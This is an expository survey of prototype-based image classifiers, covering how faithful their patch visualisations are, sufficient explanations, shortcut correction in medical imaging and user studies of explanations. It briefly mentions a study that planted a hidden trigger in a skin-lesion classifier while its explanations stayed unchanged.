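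Ma and colleagues also tested whether the additional patches helped people. Crowd workers saw the explanations for the two species the network scored highest and had to choose which one it had predicted. They were right 62.1 per cent of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The difference was statistically significant, but the test used only ten photographs, so other photographs might give a different result.

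Showing several patches helps only if viewers can see what the patches have in common. If every patch in a ball is a compressed photograph of a head, viewers will notice the heads and miss the compression. An example from outside the ball would be more informative, such as the same head without compression, shown with its lower score. In 2021, Meike Nauta and colleagues developed a related method for measuring how much visual characteristics such as colour, shape and texture matter to each prototype. As Ma and colleagues point out, viewers who learn that texture matters still don't know which texture, but they could learn both from several patches shown with these measurements.

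## Whether the patches and prototypes shown account for the decision

Showing several patches helps viewers only if the patches contain the pixels that affected the network's comparison. ProtoPNet compares latent vectors, and a separate step draws the result as rectangles on two photographs. A rectangle can leave out pixels that affected the match. Even if every rectangle is accurate, the few matches that fit on a screen may not be enough to determine the label.

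### What one cell of the grid depends on

Each of the 49 cells in ProtoPNet's grid corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square in the photograph. The heat map treats each cell's score as if it came only from the pixels in that square. To display a match, the program draws a rectangle around the highest-scoring 5 per cent of pixels in the heat map.

A latent feature's receptive field, the set of pixels that can influence it, is usually much larger than its cell. A typical layer in an image network computes each value from a 3 by 3 block of values in the layer below. A value in the second layer therefore depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and a value in the tenth on 21 by 21. Networks also shrink the grid between layers, which makes receptive fields grow faster. By the last layers, a single cell may depend on the whole photograph, so a high score for a cell on a bird's head could come partly from the branch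 below the bird.

*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that the rectangle also tends to include many pixels that don't matter. The heat map is also flawed because it colours all 49 scores, although the network uses only the highest.

The model uses the comparison in latent space to make its prediction, but the visualization of that comparison plays no part in the prediction. The visualization can therefore misrepresent the comparison, even when the model is interpretable by design.

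### A yellow square on stop signs

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, tested whether the display could reveal a known shortcut. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in a set of traffic-sign photographs, and trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes for each of five kinds of sign. None of the stop-sign prototypes clearly showed the square, but two seemed to show part of it. The researchers removed those two, then retuned the network's final weights. The table gives the percentage of stop signs the network recognised at each stage.

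| Test photographs | Full network | Two prototypes removed | Final weights retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Stop signs without it | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |

Removing the prototypes seemed to work until the weights changed. The network then recognised most signs with the square again, but it recognised no more of the signs without the square than before. The other eight prototypes must also have carried information about the square, although their heat maps did not show it.

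In another test, they put the square on 15 per cent of the stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. Only one of the ten speed-limit prototypes appeared to show the square. Removing that prototype raised the network's accuracy on stop signs with squares from 1.0 to 6.5 per cent, but retuning the weights lowered it to 2.5 per cent. A developer who trusted the display would have deleted the one suspicious prototype and kept a network that still misclassified almost every stop sign with a square.

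Gautam and colleagues propose a more precise display called prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). PRP takes a prototype's similarity score, assigns all of it to the winning cell, and divides it among that cell's latent features, giving more to those on which the patch and the prototype are closest. It then passes these shares back through the layers to the pixels, in proportion to how much each input contributed. If a value of 10 came from inputs that contributed 8 and 2, they receive 80 and 20 per cent of its share.

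In a network trained with the square on half the stop signs, PRP showed that all ten stop-sign prototypes responded to the square, some only weakly. PRP also helped identify an accidental shortcut in a standard photograph collection, where 15 to 20 per cent of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the usual heat map marked a corner containing both grass and the watermark, while PRP marked the watermark text.

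Gautam and colleagues tested PRP's accuracy by adding pixels from a real stop sign to a random image, starting with those that either PRP or the heat map ranked as most relevant. The similarity score rose faster with PRP's ranking than with the heat map's. But PRP is a post-hoc explanation, so showing what the network compared still requires the kind of explanation the network was designed to avoid.

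### Rectangles that miss the bird

The usual display can also make a network look worse than it is. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) blackened the pixels that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree displays ranked highest, up to 2 per cent of the image, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. If the score hardly falls, the display has marked the wrong pixels. The table gives the average fraction of the score that remained for matches in test photographs, with the same type of backbone in every case.

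| Network and photographs | Usual display | PRP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, whole bird photographs | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

ProtoTree's usual display was barely better than a random ranking. ProtoPNet's display did better on birds, perhaps because the photographs were cropped, so a rectangle was less likely to miss the bird entirely.

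Xu-Darme and colleagues also counted how many displayed patches were almost entirely background, with less than 5 per cent of their area on the bird. For ProtoTree's matches in test photographs, the share was 51.9 per cent with the usual display and 0.5 per cent with PRP. A user of the usual display would conclude that the network often compared branches and sky, when it mostly compared birds.

The low PRP figure is not conclusive by itself, since a method that favoured sharp edges would also mark more bird than sky. The blackening test is better evidence, because the pixels that PRP marked had more effect on the score.

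For ProtoPNet, the choice of display made less difference. With one backbone, the share of background patches fell only from 8.8 to 8.0 per cent, and with another from 23.3 to 16.6 per cent. Most of ProtoPNet's apparent background matches may therefore be real. Still, anyone who counts background prototypes, or tests whether a prototype stays on the same body part, should first check that the display marks the right pixels.

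Each cell covers about 2 per cent of the photograph, but a match can also depend on a larger area. For ProtoPNet prototypes with one backbone, blackening less than 2 per cent of the image, in the order given by PRP, removed four fifths of the similarity score on average. With the other backbone, and for ProtoTree, the same reduction required blackening about 7 per cent.

### Changing only the pixels outside the rectangle

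If a marked rectangle contains everything that matters to a match, changing the rest of the photograph should not affect the match. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test this by measuring spatial misalignment, which they define as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that can result from altering only pixels outside the rectangle.

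The exact maximum is hard to find, so the program searches for a damaging change in 40 small steps. For each bird photograph, it takes the prototype with the highest score and tries to lower that score by altering only the pixels outside the prototype's rectangle. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that small changes can move a match, but the program they used could also alter the region where the match began.

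The benchmark measures the relative fall in the score, which was 75 per cent in one example, and how far the rectangle moves:

location change = 1 − (area shared by both rectangles) / (area covered by either)

If two rectangles of 100 pixels share 50, together they cover 150, so the location change is 1 − 50/150, or 67 per cent.

ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and TesNet all showed some misalignment. ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except location change. TesNet, which multiplies a patch by a prototype instead of measuring the distance between them, was the least vulnerable. It did about as well without its special training penalties, so Sacha and colleagues suspect its similarity function makes it less vulnerable.

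Such a search finds how much the pixels outside the rectangle can affect the score in a bad case, which may be much more than they do in an ordinary photograph. Still, the rectangle can't fully explain a score if changing the pixels around it can remove most of it.

Sacha and colleagues also propose changing the network instead of the display. During training, the program runs each photograph through the network twice, once as it is and once with everything outside a prototype's active region blacked out, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. It can also cover random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The method reduced misalignment in all four networks, most in ProtoPNet, but the second pass made training about 40 per cent slower.

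Other work on more faithful explanations for such networks includes *Keep the Faith* (2023) and *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), which introduced PixPNet. The PixPNet paper tests a display by restoring pixels in order of relevance until the original similarity score returns. If the receptive field covers a quarter of the image, a faithful display should recover the score once a quarter of the pixels are restored, because pixels outside the field cannot affect it. The paper reports that its method of tracing patches to pixels identified the relevant pixels better than PRP or the usual display.

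### A royal beak on an emperor penguin

Even if the rectangles are right, the matches on the screen may still be compatible with another label. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) show this in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, using an invented five-prototype network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table gives the weights and the similarity scores for two images.

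| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, first image | Score, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first image, the emperor's total is 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47 and the royal's is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115, so the network labels it a royal penguin. If the display shows only the best match, the explanation is that the royal beak scored 8 and, by implication, that no other prototype scored higher.

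The explanation for the first image is also true of the second, but the second image has much stronger emperor features. Its totals are 137 for the emperor and 115 for the royal, so the network labels it an emperor penguin. The explanation was therefore true of the first image but not sufficient to determine its label.

Showing the two best matches solves the problem here, because the viewer then knows that the royal beak scored 8, the emperor's neck patch scored 3, and nothing else scored above 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and the black back both score 3 and the crests score 0. The emperor then gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 points and the royal gets 15 + 80 = 95, so the label is certain. With only the royal beak shown, the worst case is 216 points for the emperor and 120 for the royal.

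The second match supports the rival class, the emperor penguin, but the explanation is incomplete without it. Its low score shows that the evidence for the rival is weak, and a display of only the winner's prototypes would leave that out.

### Limits on the prototypes not mentioned

Soria and colleagues call a sufficient explanation of this kind an abductive latent explanation (ALE). It is a set of conditions on an image's latent features, and every image that meets them gets the same label. Earlier researchers built similar explanations by finding a set of pixels whose values guarantee the label. Those explanations take a lot of computation to find, and people learn little from a list of pixels.

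The statements in an ALE can be prototype scores, as in the penguin example, or distances between individual patches and prototypes. A known distance also limits the distances to other prototypes, because of the triangle inequality. If z is a patch, p is a prototype in the explanation and q is one that it doesn't mention, then

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

The distance between p and q is fixed after training, so the program can look it up. For example, the workshop's centroids A and B are 4 apart and the 2 × 1 tile is 1 from A, so the tile must be between 3 and 5 from B. With ProtoPNet's similarity score, again ignoring ε, A scores 0.69 and B scores between 0.04 and 0.11. A must therefore score higher, and there is no need to measure the distance to B. The 2 × 11 tile is 10.05 from A, which shows only that it is between 6.05 and 14.05 from B. Since B could be closer,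 a sufficient explanation must also give the distance to B.

Knowing two distances can narrow the range further. If a patch is 5 from each of two prototypes that are 6 apart, it is exactly 4 from the point halfway between them. The program can then apply the triangle inequality from that point, using a distance of 4 instead of 5.

For a photograph, the program has to consider many patches, because a prototype's score is its highest score on any patch in the grid. The program adds one patch-prototype pair at a time and updates the limits on all the scores. It stops when the predicted class would score higher than every other class even in the worst case. Then it tries removing each pair and keeps only those necessary for that guarantee, though a different set of pairs could be smaller.

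### Hundreds of prototypes, or thousands of pairs

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections and measured the length of sufficient explanations. The middle columns of the table give the average number of prototypes per explanation when the program lists them from the highest score down. The last two columns give the average number of patch–prototype pairs per explanation when the program uses the triangle inequality. For all but the first collection, the figures for pairs come from a sample of five images per class.

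| Images | Prototypes, correct label | Prototypes, wrong label | Pairs, correct label | Pairs, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 kinds | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| Small photographs, 100 kinds | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 |
| Handwritten digits | 9 | none sampled | 6 | none sampled |
| Flowers | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| Cats and dogs | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
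| Birds | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

Ten displayed prototypes are therefore far too few to account for the decisions of most of these networks. But averages aren't enough to establish Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all explanations of the original kind are misleading. Correctly labelled cars needed 12 prototypes on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them. An insufficient explanation also misleads only people who think it is complete.

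For birds, a list of 671 pairs may look longer than a list of 217 prototype scores. Soria and colleagues argue that the 671 should instead be compared with about 10,600 pairs (217 × 49), because each prototype score summarises comparisons with 49 patches. That is a reasonable way to measure how much information the guarantee uses, but the list of 217 still gives a person fewer numbers to read.

When the network mislabelled a bird, the explanation needed all 98,000 pairs of prototypes and patches (2,000 prototypes times 49 patches). Soria and colleagues suggest using the length of an explanation as a sign of uncertainty. A wrong label often scores only slightly higher than its rivals, and a small lead takes more evidence to guarantee. But the lead is much easier to compute, so explanation length would be a useful warning only if it revealed errors that a small lead did not.

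### Networks with shorter explanations

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks that don't use ordinary distances. The table gives the average number of prototypes in the shortest sufficient explanations that list prototype scores. "Gaussian" is a version of ProtoPNet in which each prototype also has a learned spread.

| Network | Birds | Flowers | Cats and dogs |
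|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | not trained | not trained |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 103 | 30 |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| Gaussian | 95 | 257 | 63 |

Soria and colleagues say that PIP-Net had the shortest explanations on all three collections. But TesNet's explanations for cats and dogs used 4.4 per cent of its prototypes, which is about 16 if it had ten for each of the 37 breeds. Training also affects explanation length. In the earlier paper, ProtoPNet's explanations for birds had an average length of 239 over correct and wrong labels together, compared with 314 in this one.

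PIP-Net suits this kind of guarantee because its weights are never negative and most are zero. Suppose an explanation lists every prototype with a nonzero weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact total, say 3. A rival class has weights of 2 and 1.5 for two prototypes that the explanation omits. Each prototype can score at most 1, so the rival could reach 3.5. If the explanation also shows that the first of these prototypes scored only 0.1, the rival can reach at most 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7, so the label is certain.

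The paper favours comparing networks by relative size, which is the length of an explanation divided by the longest one possible. This shows how much the method can leave out, but it doesn't measure a reader's effort, which depends on how much remains. One type of explanation for PIP-Net's cats and dogs was 0.1 per cent of the maximum length but still contained 190 pairs.

Even PIP-Net's average of 18 prototypes for birds is useful only if people can tell what the prototypes represent, and Schlinge and colleagues found that these prototypes usually responded to several body parts. The guarantee also covers only the latent scores, not the rectangles drawn to illustrate them.

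### Choosing between short and sufficient

Soria and colleagues accept that their explanations are often too long for people to interpret. They attribute this to the networks, which need many prototypes to settle a label, rather than to a fault in the method. That is partly right, but the method also covers cases that may never occur. The second penguin has both a strong emperor beak and a strong royal beak, which is unlikely in a photograph of a single bird. The calculated limits cover such combinations because nothing in the network rules them out. An explanation that was sufficient only for realistic photographs could be shorter, but its guarantee would depend on how someone defined "realistic".

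A short display could at least include a note on whether the matches it leaves out could reverse the label. In the penguin example, they could if the display showed only the royal beak, but not if it also showed the neck patch. The note wouldn't explain the missing matches, but it would stop viewers from taking one good match as proof.

Another option is to explain the choice between two classes. To guarantee a bird's label, the program has to rule out 199 other species, but a birdwatcher may only want to know why the network chose Lincoln's sparrow over Henslow's sparrow. Any explanation that rules out all 199 also rules out Henslow's sparrow, so the shortest explanation for the pair can't be longer than the shortest for the full set. The explanation for the pair would probably need to include some Henslow's sparrow prototypes, with scores low enough to show that they could not have changed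 the result.

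## Using prototypes to find and correct errors in medical image classifiers

An explanation that lists too few prototypes to guarantee a label can still help a developer find a fault. If one prototype in a skin cancer classifier shows a sticker beside a mole, the classifier may be relying on the sticker, whatever the other prototypes show. Because the network's last step is a weighted sum, the developer can then remove that prototype from every decision by setting its weights to zero.

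Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, using four collections of medical images, each with two classes. Most of PIP-Net's weights are zero, which leaves few enough prototypes for a person to look through. The network for skin photographs used 119 prototypes, and an average photograph matched about 14 of them.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

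In the skin collection, half the photographs of benign lesions contain a coloured patch for calibrating colours. None of the photographs of malignant lesions do, so any lesion photographed with a patch is benign. Nauta and colleagues chose the collection because of this shortcut, which researchers already knew about. Using outlines of the patches, they counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20 per cent of the places where it appeared overlapped with a patch, and they found 43 such prototypes.

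To see whether the network relied on the patches, they tested it on malignant photographs with a patch pasted in. They then set the weights of all patch-related prototypes to zero, without retraining, and repeated the tests. The table gives the percentage of photographs the network classified correctly.

| Test photographs | Original network | Patch prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
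| Malignant | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| Benign with a patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign without a patch | 95.6 | 93.8 |

Pasting in a patch made the original network miss about 209 more of the 361 malignant lesions. After the change, it made the network miss only about 13 more. Overall accuracy was almost the same before and after the change, so it did not reveal the problem.

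The repair may still be incomplete. With the patch prototypes disabled, the network correctly classified 99.9 per cent of benign lesions with a patch and 93.8 per cent of those without. The lesions with patches may be easier to classify. Their photographs may also share a camera or a clinic, and the remaining prototypes could respond to traces of either. The pasting test can't detect such a response because it adds only the patch.

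### Hip X-rays from the emergency room

The hip X-rays, from a Dutch hospital, are a better example of discovery. Nauta and colleagues looked through the prototypes and noticed that 20 of the 42 that counted towards a fracture appeared only in one view. The hospital takes this view only in the emergency room, for patients who can't move. Many of these patients have a broken hip, so the view predicts a fracture even if the network doesn't detect the break.

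When the researchers disabled the 20 prototypes, the network abstained on about half the images with that view, giving them a score of zero. For those images, the view had been its only evidence of a fracture. Abstaining is safer than answering for a bad reason, but it means the network gives no answer for many of the patients most likely to have a fracture. The other half still received a score, perhaps because the network found the break or because other prototypes reflected the view less obviously. The study doesn't report the changed network's accuracy, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

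Some problems had to be fixed in the data instead of the network. A prototype for metal in the hand appeared in an X-ray wrongly labelled normal. Another from the ankle X-rays showed casts and splints, which revealed that the collection wrongly included follow-up images. In the public collection of bone X-rays, a prototype for the normal class showed rotated text, but Nauta and colleagues didn't test what happened without it.

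It isn't always clear whether a prototype is a shortcut. One of the two most important fracture prototypes in the hip network marked the joint, although the break is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines at the joint may be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which make a fracture more likely. We can't tell from the picture of the prototype whether a network that is supposed to find fractures should use such a clue, because that is a medical question.

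The method also depends on PIP-Net learning useful prototypes. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which proposes a competing design, trained PIP-Net on chest X-rays with 14 possible labels and got meaningful predictions for only two. The approach had not yet reached hospital staff by April 2025. *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced …* (2025), a conference abstract from Jeroen Geerdink, who also worked on the PIP-Net study, says that nobody had built an interface for using such models in clinical work, and describes one for hip fractures.

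### Radiologists mark the edge of a lesion

A developer can also guide which prototypes a model learns during training. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms. It was accurate on validation images but relied on regions with no medical relevance. They therefore had a radiologist mark, on 30 images, which parts of a lesion's margin (its edge) showed the margin's type. A spiculated margin, with spikes running into the surrounding tissue, suggests cancer, while a circumscribed margin, which is sharply outlined, suggests a benign lesion.

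Their network, IAIA-BL, adds a penalty to ProtoPNet's training. For a prototype of the correct margin type, the penalty is the square root of the sum of the squared similarity scores outside the marked region. Suppose an image has four regions with scores of 5, 3, 4 and 1, and the radiologist marked the first and last. The penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5. For a prototype of a different margin type, all four scores count, so the penalty is √51, about 7.1. For images without detailed marks, the program penalises similarity outside a box drawn around the lesion.

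The collection had 1,136 images from 484 patients, but Barnett and colleagues left out two margin types, one because it was rare and the other because it is little help in diagnosing cancer. This left 516 images, 78 of them for testing. The table compares IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet and an ordinary network. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random case of a given type above a random case of another type, so guessing gives 0.5. The other rows show how much of each prototype's most active area lay in the right place. For the ordinary network, those rows use two post-hoc heat maps instead.

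| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Active area on the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Active area on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |

A far larger share of the active area thus fell on lesions in IAIA-BL than in the other networks, without a loss of accuracy on this small test set. But training penalised activity outside the marked areas, so higher figures in the last two rows were to be expected. Still, 59 per cent of the active area was outside the margin that the radiologist considered relevant. The figures also rely on the usual heat map, which is imprecise. A more direct test would have been to change the tissue around the lesions and see whether the predictions changed.

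A second step calculates the risk of cancer from the three margin scores alone. It adds 6 times the spiculated score and subtracts 16 times the circumscribed score and 10 times the indistinct score, so a doctor can see how misclassifying the margin would change the calculated risk. Restricting the model to these scores may reduce accuracy a little. IAIA-BL's AUROC for malignancy was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted network and 0.91 for radiologists, but these differences are uncertain because there were only 75 test cases. Barnett and colleagues left the question of whether radiologists do better with the system to future research.

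### Prototypes to forget and prototypes to keep

Marking images one by one is slow, and a mark on one mammogram doesn't tell the program where to look on the next. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, ask for feedback on prototypes instead. Their program, ProtoPDebug, shows the training images that match each prototype best. If a match looks like a shortcut, the user marks it as something to forget, and the program stores a cut-out of that region. The user can also mark good matches to keep. The program then retrains the network with two extra terms:

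- The forgetting term takes the highest similarity between any of a class's prototypes and any cut-out forbidden for that class, and averages it over the classes.
- The remembering term rewards the network for raising the lowest similarity between a class's prototypes and the cut-outs to keep.

For example, if a class has two prototypes that score 3.0 and 0.5 against a forbidden blue square, the class adds 3.0 to the forgetting term. The cut-out stays on the list, so the penalty returns if any prototype of that class moves back towards the square. Setting a weight to zero does not guard against this once training resumes.

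In the first experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of three of five bird species. After three corrections, one for each square, ProtoPDebug performed about as well as a ProtoPNet trained without any squares. IAIA-BL's method fell short of this, even with marks on every training image. But ProtoPDebug's network sometimes began to rely on water, a new shortcut that the corrections didn't cover.

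The second experiment used the natural backgrounds of five bird species. ProtoPNet had learned prototypes of branches for some species and of sky for another. When the user rejected the branches for one species, the network learned a chain instead. After two rounds of corrections, the user accepted every prototype. The average F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive labels that are correct, rose from 0.56 to 0.62, though the score for one species fell slightly.

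The medical task was to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training set combined 250 positive images with 7,390 negative ones, drawn from two collections, one of which predates the pandemic. The classifier could use almost any difference between the two collections as a shortcut. On test images from other collections, corrections raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement but still a poor result. If these F1 scores are for the positive class, labelling all 1,744 test images positive would score 0.51.

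These experiments support correcting a network in several rounds, because removing one shortcut can lead the network to learn another that was not among its prototypes before.

### Splitting a prototype in two

Disabling a prototype works best if the prototype represents only one thing. Under the 20 per cent rule for the skin photographs, a prototype could be disabled even if up to 80 per cent of its appearances were somewhere other than a patch. If a prototype responds to both patches and a real sign of disease, disabling it removes the useful response along with the unwanted one.

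*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduces YoursProtoP, a method that lets users split a prototype that responds to two concepts. It copies the part of a PIP-Net that detects the prototype, along with its weights. The user sorts the prototype's best-matching patches into concept A, concept B or "something else". The program then trains the original to respond to A and the copy to respond to B. Because PIP-Net's prototype values for each patch add up to 1, raising one prototype's value lowers the other's.

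So that users don't have to check hundreds of prototypes, the program selects those whose patches form the most dissimilar groups. Fifty-four people, 18 for each collection, each reviewed ten selected prototypes and split the ones they found inconsistent.

| Photographs | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Splits judged an improvement | Agreement between users | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
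| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

The participants seem to have found the task manageable, but they were judging the results of their own work and didn't compare those results with a random split. They also didn't have to predict the network's decisions or find a shortcut. They agreed so often about birds and cars that one person's corrections might serve most others, which left little need to personalise them. Michalski and colleagues suggest that participants agreed less about cats and dogs because some of those prototypes mixed more than two concepts.

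Automatically splitting ten bird prototypes raised their purity (the share of patches showing the most common body part) from 0.84 to 0.90, while accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent. On computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. The study included no medical images, so it is not yet known whether doctors could use splitting to separate a shortcut from a sign of disease.

### Choosing among equally accurate networks

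Retraining after each correction can take days. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid this by calculating in advance a whole set of networks that fit the training data almost equally well. Such a collection is called a Rashomon set. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and varies only the final weights w. Near the best weights w*, the training loss is approximately

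loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. All weights whose loss stays below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. When a user rejects a prototype, the program looks for points in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there are none, it reports that the network can't do without the prototype. Users can also require a prototype they like to have at least a certain weight.

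Suppose two prototypes often match the same images and each has a weight of 1. Suppose also that changing their weights by a and b raises the loss by ½(a² + 1.8ab + b²), and that the loss may rise by at most 0.1. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second alone raises the loss by 0.5, which is over the limit. If the second weight also rises to 1.9, the loss rises by only 0.095, so the program can offer this network to the user.

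Similarly, in one of the real networks, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. In tests on birds, cars and dogs, Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 random prototypes, and Proto-RSet's networks kept their accuracy. Only setting the removed prototypes' weights to zero reduced accuracy. Retuning all the other weights after the removal also preserved accuracy, so Proto-RSet's advantages over that method are its speed and the choice it offers.

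The doubled weight could be a warning sign if the rejected prototype was a shortcut. As with the yellow square on the stop signs, a second prototype that can replace the first may carry the same information, even if its picture looks harmless. Proto-RSet guarantees a low loss on the training data, and if those data contain the shortcut, using the shortcut helps keep that loss low. Removing the shortcut completely might raise the loss above the limit.

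Nauta and colleagues suggest retraining the last layer after disabling prototypes. They cite evidence that retraining this layer on a small set of images without a shortcut can make ordinary networks stop relying on it. The choice of images seems crucial. For the skin network, the set would have to include benign lesions without patches, preferably from the same clinics as the malignant ones.

### Shortcuts that no prototype shows

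All these methods start with a person noticing something wrong. As Bontempelli and colleagues argue, a shortcut can affect a ProtoPNet's output only if its prototypes respond to it, but a person may not see the shortcut in the pictures. In the compression experiment, for instance, a user of ProtoPDebug would have had no reason to reject prototypes that matched sensible parts of the bird. An X-ray machine can leave traces across a whole image that are as faint as those of JPEG compression.

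Baniecki and Biecek deliberately built a shortcut into a PIP-Net that classifies skin lesions, so that adding a small trigger to a photograph changed its label from benign to malignant. The network could still show the same explanation as for the original photograph, so a doctor inspecting the prototypes would not have seen the trigger.

Finding nothing suspicious in the prototypes is therefore weak evidence that a medical classifier is sound. Testing the classifier on images from hospitals that supplied no training data gives stronger evidence, as does changing a suspected feature in an image and checking whether the prediction changes. Prototypes can suggest which features to change, as they did for the emergency-room view, which researchers might not otherwise have thought of.

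## What crowd workers can tell from prototype explanations

The people who found shortcuts in medical networks by inspecting prototypes were mostly researchers, who had time to look through a whole model. A user of a classifier usually sees one prediction with its explanation and has to decide whether to believe the prediction. To find out how well people do this, researchers have recruited hundreds of crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay and mostly know little about machine learning. Some studies asked them to recognise a part, some to predict a model's output, and some to notice when a model was wrong. People who do well at one of these tasks may do badly at another.

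### One prediction or four

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on 950 crowd workers, in 19 studies of 50 each. Two kinds came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The other two, from Grad-CAM and BagNet, were heat maps, which colour the regions of a photograph that count towards a class. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method for ordinary image networks. It weights the features in the network's last grid by how strongly the class score responds to them, then adds them up at each position. BagNet is a network that scores small regions separately and adds up the scores, so its heat map is part of the computation.

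In the agreement task, workers saw a photograph with the explanation for one prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four different predictions about the same photograph and had to pick the correct prediction.

Kim and colleagues hid the class names in both tasks because a worker who reads "duck" beside a photograph of a duck can answer without looking at the explanation. For the same reason, they tested all four methods on the 200 bird species, which few non-experts can tell apart. Hiding the names makes it clearer what people learn from the explanation, but it also takes away information that real users have. For example, a birdwatcher who sees the species name might reject a prediction because that species lives on another continent.

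### Accepting wrong predictions

The table shows the percentage of predictions that workers accepted as correct in the agreement task with birds.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |

With every kind of explanation, workers accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes or has just been told. A worker who sees two birds' heads side by side, and knows that the network scored them as similar, will look for resemblances and probably find some.

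However, the study doesn't establish that the explanations made people more trusting, because it compared the results only with chance. Kim and colleagues argue that workers with neither class names nor explanations would have had no basis for answering. That is a good reason to leave such a group out of the distinction task, but in the agreement task the group would have shown how often people accept a prediction by default. If they accept 70 per cent of predictions without any explanation, ProtoPNet's explanations made them more sceptical of wrong ones.

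The difference between the two acceptance rates matters more than either rate alone. It was largest for ProtoPNet, but even there it is too small to be of much use. If a network is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and people accept its predictions at the rates in the ProtoPNet row, they will accept 586 right predictions and 107 wrong ones. That makes 85 per cent of the accepted predictions right, compared with 80 per cent of all predictions. They will reject 214 right predictions and only 93 wrong ones, so someone who overruled the network whenever its explanation seemed unconvincing would be wrong to do so more than twice as often as right.

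### Finding the right answer or the network's favourite

In the distinction task, a worker who guessed would be right 25 per cent of the time. For the two heat-map methods, Kim and colleagues also asked workers which of the four classes the network had chosen. These are the percentages of correct answers for birds:

| Explanation | Right class, network correct | Right class, network wrong | Network's choice, network wrong |
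|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2 | 26.4 | 53.6 |
| BagNet | 45.6 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5 | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8 | not tested | not tested |

Grad-CAM seems clearly the most helpful when the network is correct. When the network was wrong, workers who saw Grad-CAM maps found the right class about as often as they would have by guessing, but they identified the class the network had predicted more than half the time. The maps apparently helped them see which class the network predicted, whether or not it was the right one. When the network is correct, a worker can therefore find the right class without being able to judge the prediction.

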